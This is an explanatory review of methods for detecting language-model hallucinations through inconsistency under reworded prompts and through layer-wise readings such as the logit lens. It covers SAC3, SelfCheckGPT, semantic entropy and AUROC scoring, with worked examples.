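# Detecting hallucinations in language models by inconsistency across reworded prompts and internal layers

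## What a hallucination is and why rewording a question might reveal one

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answers a question by predicting text one small piece at a time. The text usually reads well whether or not it is true. A hallucination is a fluent answer that is false or unsupported. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) uses the word in much the same sense. Hallucination detection is the attempt to identify such answers automatically, ideally without looking up the truth each time.

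Some detectors ask a model the same question in different words and compare the responses. For example, if a model has learned who wrote a novel, it should give the same name in response to "Who wrote this novel?" and "Who is this novel's author?" If the name is made up, the second wording may well produce a different one. The detector measures how much the two responses differ, either in the answers themselves or in the model's internal values that lead to them, and raises a warning when the difference is large.

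Most wrong answers don't sound unsure, so the simpler method of looking for hedges would miss them. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found no hedge in 75.3% of wrong answers. The models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7% of the time) than when they were right (11.1%), but 40.2% of answers without a hedge were still wrong.

### From a prompt to the next token

A model first splits its input, the prompt, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for looking inside such models, reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. A model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer revises every vector, partly by using the vectors of earlier tokens. A token's vector after a given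 layer is its hidden state at that layer.

After the last layer comes an output step. It multiplies the final hidden state by a large matrix, which yields one score for each token in the model's vocabulary, and a function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. If h is the final hidden state, W the matrix and norm a rescaling that the model applies first, then

p = softmax(W · norm(h)), where softmax gives token i the probability exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) for scores z.

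This p is the next-token distribution. The program picks one token from it, adds the token to the text and runs the model again to get the next one.

Models commonly pick the next token in one of two ways. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same answer every time, apart from small numerical differences between runs. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature divides all the scores before the softmax, and lowering it makes the draw favor the more probable tokens. If three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1, they have about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Because each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next, a single unlucky draw near the start can determine the course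 of the whole answer.

### Reading a prediction from the middle of the stack

The output step normally runs only after the last layer. But the hidden states at all layers have the same length, so nothing prevents a researcher from applying it earlier. For layer ℓ, the formula

p(ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(h(ℓ)))

gives a layer-wise distribution, roughly what the model would predict if it had to stop there. A researcher who writes as nostalgebraist introduced this technique, the logit lens, in 2020. On GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the distributions moved more or less steadily towards the final answer from layer to layer, as *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) recounts. Lincroft and colleagues show what such a reading looks like: in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the hidden state for "Tower" after layer 20 ranks "France" first and "Paris" third.

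It is tempting to treat these readings as the model's provisional opinion. For the early layers that is too generous. Training never fitted the middle states to the output step, so the probabilities can be badly off, and *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which warns of this, confines its own analysis to the last ten layers. In two open models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens often just returns the input token as its top prediction, and does so in more than half the layers. The tuned lens is a partial remedy. It replaces h(ℓ) with A·h(ℓ) + b before the output step, where A and b are a correction that researchers fit separately for each layer, so that the layer's distribution comes as close as possible to the final one. (Closeness here means a low KL divergence, a standard gauge of how far one distribution lies from another.)

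Even with that correction, early layers mostly predict common words. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied the tuned lens to Pythia-6.9B, another open model. At the first layer, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens of the language, compared with about a third at the last layer. Later layers changed almost 80% of those early predictions. The researchers attribute this to the first layers having gathered little context and not yet reached the facts stored in later layers, which makes a frequent word the best guess. The choice of layer therefore affects what a detector measures, because two wordings that disagree at layer 2 may differ only in whether they lead the model to predict "the" or "of".

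### Three kinds of false answer

A false or unsupported answer can come about in several ways, and rewording should not expose them all equally well.

A model that hallucinates may be guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. A model can't work out a birthday from other facts about a person, so it can answer reliably only if the date appeared often enough in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. Later training could teach it to decline to answer, but the usual tests give a point for a right answer and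 nothing for "I don't know", so a model scores better by guessing.

The model may instead have learned a falsehood. Training text contains many misconceptions, and a model can reproduce them as readily as facts. One question in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, is which cities get more rain than Seattle. Miami and New Orleans do, but one of the wrong options is that no city does. A model that picks this option because it has learned Seattle's reputation for rain isn't guessing, so there is little reason to expect a different answer on a second try.

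An answer may also contradict a document that the user supplied. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) opens with an example in which a passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. This is true of the real world, but the paper points out that a researcher who checks summaries against their sources might well call it a hallucination.

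Researchers define "hallucination" inconsistently. Some reserve the word for guesses, and some define it by instability alone. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) counts output as a hallucination only if it conflicts with the training data or the input. By that definition, a model that names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host because its training data ends in September 2023 is out of date, not hallucinating. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) keeps "hallucination" as the broad term and calls guesses "confabulations", meaning claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses "confabulation" for nearly the opposite, a confident error that persists under every equivalent prompt tested. "Guess" and "learned falsehood" are safer terms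 because they identify where the error came from without implying whether it is stable.

### The argument for rewording

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced *SAC3*, an early detector that rewords questions. They spell out an assumption they found in earlier work: a model with the relevant knowledge gives similar answers each time, while a model without that knowledge gives answers that diverge and contradict one another. Applying this reasoning to reworded questions requires four premises.

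1. *A known fact gives a stable answer under any wording.* This fails if an unfamiliar or awkward wording draws a wrong answer about a fact that the model states correctly under other wordings.
2. *A guess depends on the wording.* This fails if the model falls back on the same default guess however the question runs, or if the error is a learned falsehood and so no guess at all.
3. *The two wordings really ask the same thing.* This fails if the rewording shifts the question, so that two different answers can both be right.
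4. *The measured difference is a difference in meaning.* This fails if the score responds to phrasing, length or style while the content stays the same.

If all four hold, an answer that changes between wordings is probably a hallucination.

Rewording a question might change a guessed answer more easily than a known one because the leading tokens may be closer in probability when the model is guessing. Suppose that for a well-known fact the right token has probability 0.95 and the runner-up 0.02. A new wording shifts the scores a little, and the same token remains the most likely. For a guessed birthday, the two leading candidates might have probabilities of 0.08 and 0.07, and the same small shift could swap them. Guesses aren't always unstable, though, since a model with no knowledge of a date can still put most of its probability on one date. A falsehood that was common in the training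 text may also have a distribution as peaked as a fact's. Such an answer can become a self-consistent error, which the model repeats in every sample.

The first premise also depends on what "knows" means. If a model knows a fact only when it states the fact under every wording, the premise is true by definition. Kim and colleagues are more lenient and count knowledge as accessible if at least one equivalent prompt produces the right answer. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, are stricter than Kim and colleagues. They first check that a model answers a direct question correctly and consistently, then look for equivalent prompts that make it fail. Under either of these two readings, the premise is a claim that experiments can disprove.

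### Rewording, resampling and where to compare

Rewording a question changes the prompt, while resampling repeats the same prompt and changes only the random draws. Farquhar and colleagues use resampling. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug Sotorasib under identical instructions sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists separate names for the two approaches, "sample probing" for equivalent prompts and "model probing" for changes of temperature, though many papers don't distinguish between them.

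Repeating a question and rewording it can lead to opposite verdicts on the same answer. Zhang and colleagues asked a model three times whether 3691 is a prime number. It answered no each time, twice giving 7 and 13 as factors and once giving 7 and 19. A resampling detector that compares only the yes-or-no answers would find them consistent and miss the error. They then reworded the question in three ways, including "Can 3691 only be divided by 1 and 3691?", and the model correctly answered yes each time, contradicting its earlier answers.

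Under greedy decoding, resampling the same prompt returns the same text every time, but rewording the prompt can still change the answer. With sampling switched on, two wordings may produce different answers by chance alone. To attribute the difference to the wording, an experimenter has to decode greedily or draw several samples for each wording.

The other choice is where to make the comparison. An answer-level detector compares finished texts. It only requires sending prompts, so it works on closed commercial models, but it needs a way to tell whether two texts mean the same thing. An internal detector compares hidden states or layer-wise distributions, for instance with the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), a symmetric relative of KL divergence. This requires access to the model's weights or internal values, but it can detect differences that don't appear in the answers. For example, two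 wordings may both produce "Rome" under greedy decoding, one with a probability of 0.9 and the other with 0.4. However, a distance between two vectors has no obvious meaning, so the researcher has to show that it tracks the content of the answer rather than the wording of the question.

### Scoring a detector with AUROC

A detector gives each answer a score, with higher scores for more suspect answers. The usual measure of how well the scores work is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen false answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true one.

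| Answer | Suspicion score | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | false |
| B | 0.7 | true |
| C | 0.6 | false |
| D | 0.3 | true |
| E | 0.1 | true |

Pairing each of the two false answers with each of the three true ones gives six pairs. A outranks all three true answers, and C outranks D and E but not B. The detector therefore orders five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that assigns scores at random averages 0.5, with ties counting as half. In *Wrong with Confidence*, hedging as a signal of error has an AUROC of only 0.56.

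AUROC depends on what counts as false. Farquhar and colleagues grade their detector against all wrong answers, including learned falsehoods, which it was never meant to catch, so they treat the result as a lower bound on how well it finds guesses. AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores. If every score in the table were ten times smaller, the AUROC would still be 0.83, so it can't be used to choose the threshold, the score above which the detector should flag an answer. With a threshold of 0.5, this detector flags A, B and C, which include both false answers and one true one. At 0.8 it flags only A and misses C.

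## When two prompts ask the same question

A detector that rewords questions relies on both wordings asking the same thing, and it can raise a false alarm when they don't.

### What makes two questions equivalent

Two questions are semantically equivalent if, under the same assumptions, they would have the same set of correct answers whatever the facts turned out to be. "Who wrote *Emma*?" and "Who is the author of *Emma*?" are equivalent. "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city hosted the 2024 Summer Olympics?" both have the answer Paris, but they aren't equivalent, because they are about different facts and a model can know one without the other. Most questions also leave some assumptions unstated. For example, "Can 3691 only be divided by 1 and 3691?", a rewording from Zhang and colleagues, is equivalent to asking whether 3691 is prime only if "divided" means "divided without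 a remainder".

Questions on the same topic can share almost every word and still differ in meaning, as "When did Austen write *Emma*?" and "Why did Austen write *Emma*?" do. Entailment is closer to equivalence, but it can hold in only one direction. A bridge that opened before 1900 also opened before 1950, so a yes to "Did it open before 1900?" also answers "Did it open before 1950?", but a no does not.

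Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question, or numbering them instead of lettering them, changes what the model has to output without changing the question. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) report in *Flaw or Artifact?* that switching from letters to numbers reversed the ranking of four open models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. To avoid such effects, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, kept the options in their original order and reworded only the question.

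### Generating and checking rewordings

In SAC3, Zhang and colleagues use a language model both to write the rewordings and to check them. The first prompt asks for a set number of equivalent questions, 10 in their experiments. A second prompt shows the original question beside one candidate and asks whether the two are semantically equivalent. They discard the candidates judged not equivalent, and the model under test answers the rest. They report how well the whole detector works, but not how often this filter is right.

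A bare yes-or-no prompt leaves the judging model to decide how much change is too much. One example in *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026), an audit of rewritten statements, starts with the claim that people often mistake familiarity for understanding. A DeepSeek model rejected an edit that only changed "often" to "always", but then approved a longer rewrite that made the same change among others, calling the shift minor. When the prompt included a checklist, the model rejected the longer rewrite too.

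*Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt with explicit criteria for rewordings. A rewording fails if it adds a question, a condition or any other information, or if it changes an entity, time, place, number or relationship. The rewording must also name the main entities of the original, and it mustn't bury the question in explanation. Word order, style and sentence structure may change.

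Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, instead ask whether a reader who never saw the original would reach the same answer from the new version alone. A rewording may change "30 minutes" to "half an hour", but not "8 days" to "72 hours". Because this test compares answers, it would accept the Olympics question as a rewording of the one about France's capital, which Yu and colleagues' criteria would reject. It also allows a rewording to split a problem into several smaller questions, which Yu and colleagues forbid. "Meaning-preserving" therefore covers different rewordings in the two papers.

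*Bridging External and Parametric Knowledge* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DSSP-RAG, a system that rewords each question once and compares the model's layers under the two wordings to decide whether to look up documents. Sui and colleagues prompt the model for a rewording with the same meaning and number of tokens "using AutoTokenizer", a software tool that splits text into tokens. Equal length presumably makes the two prompts easier to compare. But a prompt alone can't make a model run the tool, so the model can only imitate the examples it is given. The paper describes no step that checks the result.

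### What Hallucination-R1 trained and found

Yu and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write rewordings that make other models fail, rather than to detect hallucinations. They count a wrong answer to a reworded question as a hallucination only if the same model answered the original question correctly.

Training used about 7,000 factual questions that Qwen2.5-3B already answered correctly. In the first stage, the model wrote a group of candidate rewordings for each question, and DeepSeek-V3 judged whether each kept the meaning. Those that didn't earned nothing. The others earned one point plus a diversity bonus, d, which was larger the less a candidate resembled the rest of its group. In the second stage, Qwen2.5-3B also answered the reworded question under greedy decoding, and DeepSeek-V3 graded the answer. The grade e was 0 for a match with the reference answer, 1 for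 a broader, narrower or abbreviated version of it, and 2 for a mismatch. For a rewording that kept the meaning, the reward was then

R = 1 + d + e if e > 0, and R = 0 if e = 0.

A faithful rewording therefore did not count as a success if the model still answered it correctly. The prompt also specified a confusing style, with features such as double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language, so the resulting questions are harder than most that users would type.

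Yu and colleagues compared several models as writers of rewordings on TruthfulQA. The diversity score is higher when rewordings overlap less.

| Model writing the rewordings | Meaning kept | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 64.7% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-3B after the first stage | 80.4% | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-3B after both stages | 87.5% | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.4% | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.3% | 0.40 |

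Qwen3-4B looks the most reliable largely because it writes near-copies of the original questions. The model being tested is unlikely to change its answer to a near-copy, so agreement is weak evidence that it has learned the fact. In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026), the rewording model returned eight questions without changing a character. Those questions necessarily scored perfect agreement under every prompt tested.

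The fully trained model's rewordings turned many right answers wrong. On SimpleQuestions, the source of the training questions, a single rewording that passed the judge did this to 40.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's right answers, and at least one of five rewordings did it to 86.7%. For GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025, the figures were 9.9% and 26.0%.

How much of this is real depends on the judge. Human annotators found that 83% of the rewordings in a sample of 100 TruthfulQA questions kept the meaning, against the judge's 87.5% for the full set. If the sample is representative, the judge wrongly passed at least 4 or 5 rewordings in every 100. That hardly matters for Qwen2.5-3B, which lost 48.0% of its right answers on TruthfulQA to a single rewording. But GPT-5 lost only 6.2%, and faulty rewordings could account for much of that. (With so small a sample, the gap between the humans and the judge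 could also be chance.)

Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned another model, Qwen3-8B, on such rewordings paired with the right answers. Before this training, it answered 38.3% of SimpleQuestions correctly under at least one of up to eight rewordings, but only 6.1% under all of them. Afterwards, the figures were 35.4% and 16.9%. The training seems to have made existing knowledge more stable without adding to it. Before the training, the model gave a wrong answer to at least one rewording of most questions it could answer correctly, which is a problem for detectors.

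### Hard cases

One example in the DSSP-RAG prompt rewords "What is cause of death of performer of song How Do U Want It?" as "performer of song How Do U Want It, what is cause him die?" If each word and punctuation mark counts as a token, both come to 15, so the example meets the length rule. Most readers can work out what the second version means, and the two are arguably equivalent. But they make a poor test, because the broken grammar alone may cause errors and shift the hidden states, even in a model that has learned how the performer died.

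Another example rewords "Where was the place of death of Yazid III's father?" as "father of Yazid III Where was place of death of him?" The word "him" could mean the caliph Yazid III or his father. Both died in or near Damascus, so a model that took "him" to mean Yazid could still give the expected answer, and its two answers would agree even though it had answered different questions.

An ambiguous name can cause a false alarm even when the rewording is faultless. "What is the capital of Georgia?" and "Which city is Georgia's capital?" have the same two correct answers, Tbilisi and Atlanta. If a model answers Tbilisi to one and Atlanta to the other, a detector flags the disagreement, although neither answer is false. The question therefore needs a single correct answer as well as an equivalent rewording. Specifying the US state only in the rewording would break the equivalence, so the original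 question has to be precise before it is reworded.

Level of detail is harder to control. "In which country did Yazid III's father die?" is plainly a different question from "Where did he die?", but "where" doesn't specify whether to name a city or a country. Sui and colleagues show a model answering "Damascus" to one wording and "Damascus, Syria" to the other. They also asked where the director of the film *Akcja Pod Arsenałem* graduated, and got "University of Warsaw" and "Poland". The correct answer is the National Film School in Łódź, Poland. The first answer is therefore false and should be flagged, but it doesn't contradict the second, which is broad but correct. Hallucination-R1's training has a related weakness, because an answer that is merely broader than the reference gets a grade of 1 and earns a reward. This gives the model some incentive to change the level of detail instead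 of exposing an error.

Rewording a yes-or-no question can reverse its correct answer. Zhang and colleagues found that ChatGPT consistently gave the wrong answer to "Is pi smaller than 3.2?" The correct answer is yes, but it becomes no if the question is reworded as "Is pi at least 3.2?" The two questions are equivalent only if each answer is read as a full statement, that pi is below 3.2, rather than as a single word. A detector that compares only the words "yes" and "no" would flag a model that answered both questions correctly and pass one that contradicted itself by saying yes to both. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare each question and answer as a pair. Lunardi and colleagues avoid the problem by telling their rewording model not to use negations.

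### How often automatic rewordings change the meaning

Estimates of how often rewording changes a prompt's meaning depend on the model that does the rewording and on which changes the check can detect. In an audit of 400 automatic rewordings, *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* found that 13 (3.25%) changed a number and six broke off mid-sentence. Comparing numbers wouldn't reveal a changed name or relationship, so the true rate of altered meanings may well be higher.

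Small error rates add up when a detector uses many rewordings. If each rewording has an independent 3.25% chance of changing the question, the chance that at least one of ten changes it is 1 − 0.9675¹⁰, or about 28%. At the 12.5% failure rate of the trained Hallucination-R1 model, it's about 74%. A detector that flags any disagreement would then flag many correct answers. Averaging over the rewordings, as SAC3 does, limits the effect of a single bad rewording.

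Filters help with some kinds of rewording more than others. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) had people check 4,452 automatic rewordings for meaning, naturalness and whether they made the requested change, then tuned automatic filters to match these judgments. The human annotators had accepted 92.6% of the rewordings that passed the filters when the task was to make the style more formal, but only 66.6% for synonyms and 42.6% for switches between active and passive voice. Some of the rejected rewordings kept the original meaning. The annotators hardly agreed about synonyms, with a kappa of 0.16 to 0.23 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), so there is no firm standard for judging a filter on synonyms.

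Many studies do less checking than this. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) acknowledges that it did not explicitly check its automatic rewordings on two benchmarks. Lunardi and colleagues tested 34 models on five rewordings per question and found that, on average, 15% to 30% of questions drew more than one answer. Part of their evidence that the rewordings kept the original meaning is that the number of distinct answers rose steadily as they added rewordings. But rewordings that changed the question would also add new answers, so the steady rise can't rule them out. They leave manual checks to future work.

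### How much of the instability comes from scoring

Even when rewordings preserve a question's meaning, a rigid scoring method can make a stable model look unstable. Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 instruction templates, which varied how the prompt introduced the task and asked for an answer but kept the question's content the same. When they scored Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge by which option it gave the highest probability, its accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When a second language model judged its written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. Strict text matching has a similar flaw on open-ended questions because it can mark a correct synonym as wrong.

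However, accuracy can stay the same while answers change, as when ten questions go from right to wrong and ten others from wrong to right. Human graders in the same study found that only 73% of questions kept the same verdict, right or wrong, under all 12 templates. This figure is more relevant to a detector, which works on single questions, and it suggests that a good deal of instability remains even with better scoring.

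Thakur and colleagues also used a language model as judge, with temperature 0, and still found many changes. Across eight models, splitting a problem into smaller questions turned 48.9% of previously correct answers wrong. Changing only the white space did the same to 11.7%, so some answers flip even when the wording stays the same. The 48.9% may partly reflect bad rewordings. In one example, Microsoft's Phi-4 model correctly added up the thickness of four books, but it replied to the split version that it had too little information. The paper prints only parts of that version, and those parts contain none of the measurements. If the full text also lacks them, Phi-4's reply was correct. Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that no human checked the rewordings or the scores.

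A model used as a judge also makes mistakes. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), a judge labeled 52.9% of 138 answers as hallucinated although human annotators had accepted all of them. The rate fell to 23.2% after the researchers cut each answer down to its core. If a model answers one version of a prompt with only a name and another version with the same name plus a sentence of background, such a judge may accept the first answer and reject the second. *JudgeSense* (2026) reports that judges can also be sensitive to the wording of their own instructions, and argues that researchers should measure this sensitivity before relying on a judge to remove the problem.

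## Disagreement between the answers to reworded questions

Rewording a question takes more model calls than repeating it, so a detector that rewords questions is worth using only if it catches false answers that repetition misses. The right baselines are therefore detectors that resample a single prompt.

### Repeating one prompt

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) checks a long answer one sentence at a time. The model writes its main answer at temperature 0, then N more answers to the same prompt at temperature 1. In the version that worked best, a language model judges whether each new answer supports a given sentence of the main answer. Yes counts as 0, no as 1 and any other reply as 0.5. The sentence's score is the average over the N answers, so 15 noes and 5 yeses give 0.75. Another version, which needs less computation, uses a small classifier for natural language inference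 (NLI), the task of judging whether one text entails or contradicts another.

Manakul and colleagues tested this on 238 encyclopedia-style passages that GPT-3 had written, mostly about people. Annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The detectors were scored by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR), which is roughly the average share of flagged sentences that are false as the detector flags more and more sentences. With N = 20, the prompt version scored 0.934 and the NLI version 0.925, while the best score from GPT-3's own token probabilities was 0.875. These scores are less impressive than they look, because flagging sentences at random would score about 0.73, the share of false sentences in the test.

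Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, suits short answers better. The model answers a question ten times at temperature 1. A second model then sorts the answers into clusters by meaning, putting two answers together if each entails the other in the context of the question. If P(c) is the probability of cluster c, the semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c), summed over all clusters.

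The full method computes P(c) from the model's token probabilities. A discrete version, which works about as well, uses the share of answers that fall in each cluster. Suppose a model gives these ten answers when asked for the capital of Australia:

| Meaning | Answers | P(c) | −P(c) ln P(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | "Canberra" (3 times), "It's Canberra" (2), "The capital is Canberra" (1) | 0.6 | 0.31 |
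| Sydney | "Sydney" (2), "It's Sydney" (1) | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Melbourne | "Melbourne" (1) | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The semantic entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same and ln 10, about 2.30, if they all had different meanings. Several of the six different strings differ only in phrasing, so counting each string as a separate answer, without clustering, would raise the entropy to 1.70.

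Semantic entropy measures how much the sampled answers vary in meaning, regardless of which answer the user received. It would still be 0.90 if six answers had named Sydney and three Canberra. A score like SelfCheckGPT's depends on the answer being tested. "Canberra" scores 0.4 because four of the ten samples disagree with it, and "Sydney" scores 0.7 because seven do.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning. However, the method can make mistakes when it clusters answers by meaning. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a Llama 2 model sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes just "1998". The method put these answers in separate clusters and wrongly raised a warning. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), which tested 16 uncertainty methods on five models,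 reports that uncertainty scores are also inflated by questions with several right answers and deflated by ambiguous questions.

Later results differ so much that scores are comparable only within a single study. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested small models on trivia questions. On Llama-3.2-3B, a simple word-overlap baseline had an AUROC of 0.836, compared with 0.723 for SelfCheckGPT's NLI version and 0.691 for semantic entropy. On Qwen2.5-3B, semantic entropy led with 0.892, and the word-overlap baseline had 0.873. The samples were small (the 95% interval for semantic entropy on Llama runs from 0.499 to 0.859), so the order may be chance, but clustering by meaning may also add little when answers are only a word or two long. In *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone scored only 0.595, while a combination of 31 features that included it scored 0.825. Stability under paraphrase is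 another of the 31, but the comparison adds too many features at once to show how much it contributes.

### How SAC3 scores an answer

Zhang and colleagues designed SAC3 for false answers that a model repeats in every sample. It works in five steps.

1. The model under test answers the original question.
2. A language model writes k rewordings, and a filter discards those that change the meaning.
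3. The model under test answers each rewording n times.
4. A language model compares each new question and its answer, taken as a pair, with the original pair. Equivalent pairs get 0 and the rest get 1.
5. The score is the average of these values.

If P₀ is the original pair, Pⱼᵢ the j-th rewording with its i-th answer, and C the comparison in step 4, then

Z = (1 / kn) · Σⱼ Σᵢ C(P₀, Pⱼᵢ).

The experiments used k = 10 and n = 1, so Z is the share of the ten rewordings whose answers conflict with the answer to the original question. For the resampling baseline, Zhang and colleagues kept the formula but repeated the original question ten times at temperature 1.

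In the earlier example of 3691, the model originally answered that the number isn't prime because 7 and 13 divide it. (Neither does, since 7 × 527 is 3689 and 13 × 284 is 3692.) It answered "no" again in all three repetitions, so the resampling score is 0/3 = 0. Comparing the factors as well would have given 1/3, because it named 19 instead of 13 in one repetition. It answered "yes" to all three rewordings, so Z = 3/3 = 1, the highest possible score.

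A score of 1 means that the original answer disagrees with the others, but it doesn't show which answer is correct. If the model had first said yes and then answered no to three rewordings, Z would also be 1, and SAC3 would have flagged a true answer.

SAC3 can also bring in a second model, the verifier. The verifier answers the original question, which gives a score Z_M, and the rewordings, which gives Z_QM. The combined score is

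Z_all = Z + λ(Z_M + Z_QM),

where λ is the weight given to the verifier. In the example, the verifier said yes every time, so with λ = 1 the combined score is 1 + (1 + 1) = 3, again the maximum. These extra terms measure something other than consistency, since two models can disagree even when each is perfectly consistent.

### SAC3's results on GPT-3.5

Zhang and colleagues tested SAC3 on answers to four kinds of question. HotpotQA questions require combining two or more facts, and Natural Questions come from real Google searches. The table gives AUROC with GPT-3.5 as the model under test. The last column shows the results when Guanaco-33B, an open model, is added as a verifier.

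| Questions | Resampling | Rewording | Rewording with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 0.659 | 0.994 | – |
| US senators | 0.561 | 0.997 | – |
| HotpotQA | 0.742 | 0.813 | 0.870 |
| Natural Questions | 0.705 | 0.772 | 0.772 |

The near-perfect result on primes overstates how well the method works. All 500 questions ask about prime numbers, so the true answer is always yes. Zhang and colleagues inserted the false answer "No, it is not a prime number" into half of the test cases, rather than using the model's own mistakes, and left the other half true. SAC3 therefore only had to separate yes from no. A model that said yes to every reworded question, whatever the number, would contradict all the false answers and none of the true ones, giving a perfect AUROC of 1. But if the number were 3,693, which is 3 × 1,231, the same model would still say yes to the rewordings, and SAC3 would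 flag the correct answer, no. The senator questions, which ask whether a given state ever had a senator from a given college, have the same flaw, except that the true answer is always no.

HotpotQA and Natural Questions are a fairer test because GPT-3.5 wrote the answers and people labeled them. Rewording raised the AUROC by about 0.07 on each. With 250 examples per set, roughly half of them false, an AUROC near 0.77 has a margin of error of about 0.06 either way. But both detectors scored the same answers, so the difference between them is more certain than either figure alone. Rewording also raised the AUROC with GPT-4, from 0.797 to 0.872 on HotpotQA and from 0.763 to 0.829 on Natural Questions, and with Google's PaLM 2, by 0.070 and 0.048. The advantage on open questions is therefore probably real, though far smaller than the one on primes.

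The verifier helped only on HotpotQA. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to Guanaco outperforming GPT-3.5 on those questions, while GPT-3.5 was competitive on Natural Questions. A user would have to know which model is stronger on a topic before deciding how much weight to give the verifier.

Performance improved as the number of rewordings rose from two to ten, but the gains faded after about five, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that two to four are enough in practice. The gains may fade because the first five rewordings leave few false answers for the next five to detect. If a model has a 50% chance of repeating a false answer each time the question is reworded, it will repeat that answer through three rewordings 12.5% of the time and through five about 3% of the time. However, if the model learned the falsehood in training, it may repeat it through all ten.

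### Why agreement reflects the model's confidence

Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, explain mathematically why the share of rewordings that agree should mean anything. Take a multiple-choice question with two serious candidates, A and B, and let m be the amount by which A's score exceeds B's before the softmax. The model's probability for A is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

If p is 0.9, m is ln 9, or about 2.2. Under greedy decoding, the model answers A every time, so someone who sees only the text can't tell whether p is 0.9 or 0.51.

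If each rewording shifts the margin by a random amount ε, the model still answers A as long as m + ε is above zero. Yang and colleagues prove that if ε follows a logistic distribution with mean 0 and scale 1, this happens with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), which is exactly p. The logistic distribution is a bell-shaped curve whose cumulative probability has the same formula as a two-way softmax. Nine in ten rewordings would then give A, and counting them would recover the hidden 0.9.

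If the shifts from rewording have a scale of s instead of 1, the share of rewordings that give A becomes 1 / (1 + e^(−m/s)). With s = 2, the 0.9 shrinks to 0.75, and with s = 0.5 it grows to almost 0.99. Dividing the margin by s has the same effect as changing the temperature, so Yang and colleagues call the shrinking "tempering". Random sampling adds another shift, which *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) classes as decoding uncertainty, as opposed to input uncertainty, which comes from the prompt. In Yang and colleagues' approximation, two shifts with scales s₁ and s₂ combine into a total scale of √(s₁² + s₂²), so rewording tempers the estimate further even when the model already samples.

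Tempering can improve calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. A model is well calibrated if about 90% of the answers it gives with 0.9 confidence are right. If only 75% are right, the model is overconfident, and rewordings with s = 2 happen to correct it exactly by lowering the estimate from 0.9 to 0.75. If 90% are right, the same rewordings make the estimate too low. For any s, agreement between answers reflects only the model's own confidence, which can be as high for a learned falsehood as for a fact.

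Yang and colleagues tested the idea on Mistral-7B and two sizes of Llama 2, all open models, using three sets of multiple-choice science questions. They reworded each question ten ways, took the most common answer as the prediction, and used its share of the ten answers as the confidence. On ARC-Challenge with Mistral-7B, rewordings that made the question longer gave an AUROC of 0.847. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.133, compared with 0.258 when a single answer per question was given 100% confidence. But accuracy fell from 74.2% to 60.2%.

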